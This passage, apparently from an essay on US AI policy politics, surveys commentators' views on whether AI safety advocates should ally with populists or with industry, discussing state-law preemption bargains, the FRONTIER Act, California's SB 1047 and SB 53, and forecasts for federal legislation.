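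Shakeel Hashim made a similar diagnosis but reached a different conclusion. In the spring, his Transformer article *AI populism's safety problem* described safety concerns as a "very junior partner" in the coalition against AI and said its foundations "look shaky." His evidence was a bill by Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to stop data centre construction until Congress passed AI legislation. When they announced it, Sanders talked about human extinction, while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for problems such as deepfakes and electricity prices. But Hashim doubted that experts could win strict rules by themselves, so he thought populism might be the only way to get catastrophic risk considered at all. Another Transformer article, *The AI safety movement needs normies*, also argues for a broad public base.

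Dean Ball, who drafted much of the White House's 2025 AI plan, would look for allies elsewhere. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that people who fear an AI catastrophe are "more at home on the political right" because many left-wing critics don't believe the technology is powerful enough to be dangerous. Sanders, who recently called for a ban on superintelligence, is an exception. Ball has distrusted the wider alliance for some time. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that covered the fight over SB 1047, quoted him calling a partnership between safety advocates, unions and campaigners against misinformation "an unholy alliance."

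Ball and Leicht both favour a bargain between safety advocates and the industry. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht proposed giving companies a broad override of state AI laws in return for narrow rules on frontier models. He argued that both sides would otherwise lose influence to populists. The bargain's serious weakness is that a broad override is the clause most likely to bring back the coalition that won in 2025. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors tried something close to this bargain in their June draft, then narrowed the override after the reaction.

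Some potential allies don't want to join. Chen, in *The Siren Song of AI Safety*, urged people concerned with present harms to resist the "AI safety" label, because he thinks audits and evaluations could legitimise the industry's collection of data. Chen works at Data & Society, which opposed the 2025 ban. On the right, The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* attacked Humans First as a creation of AI safety donors and called its agenda censorship. Bannon's associate Joe Allen helped found the group, and his views on AI long predate it, but the accusation could still put off conservative legislators.

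Party politics could strain the alliance further. Leicht wrote in *AI & Jobs* (2025) that Republicans would find it hard to turn against AI while they were in government and depended on technology donors. Saunders, in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, sees AI dividing populists from college-educated cosmopolitans inside both parties, which would make an alliance between Sanders and Bannon less surprising. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Schneier on Security, March 2026) suggested that local protests against data centres might become a national movement that split Trump's supporters. Voters then rejected data centres in almost every local ballot in November, though those votes don't show what they think about testing models.

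Other forecasters expect no federal law. In late 2025, the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) thought a deal on preemption would probably fail because it needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and a patchwork of state laws seemed inevitable to Jung. Both forecasts came before Democrats won the Senate. The new majority will no longer need Republican leaders to schedule a vote, but it will need the support of four Republican senators and the president, who are likely to want some preemption in return.

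Leicht and Hashim disagree mainly about whether a precise law can pass without public pressure, and California's experience supports both of them. SB 53 followed a report by experts and faced little public controversy. But Newsom commissioned that report only after SB 1047 had become a national fight, with actors supporting the bill and much of Silicon Valley opposing it.
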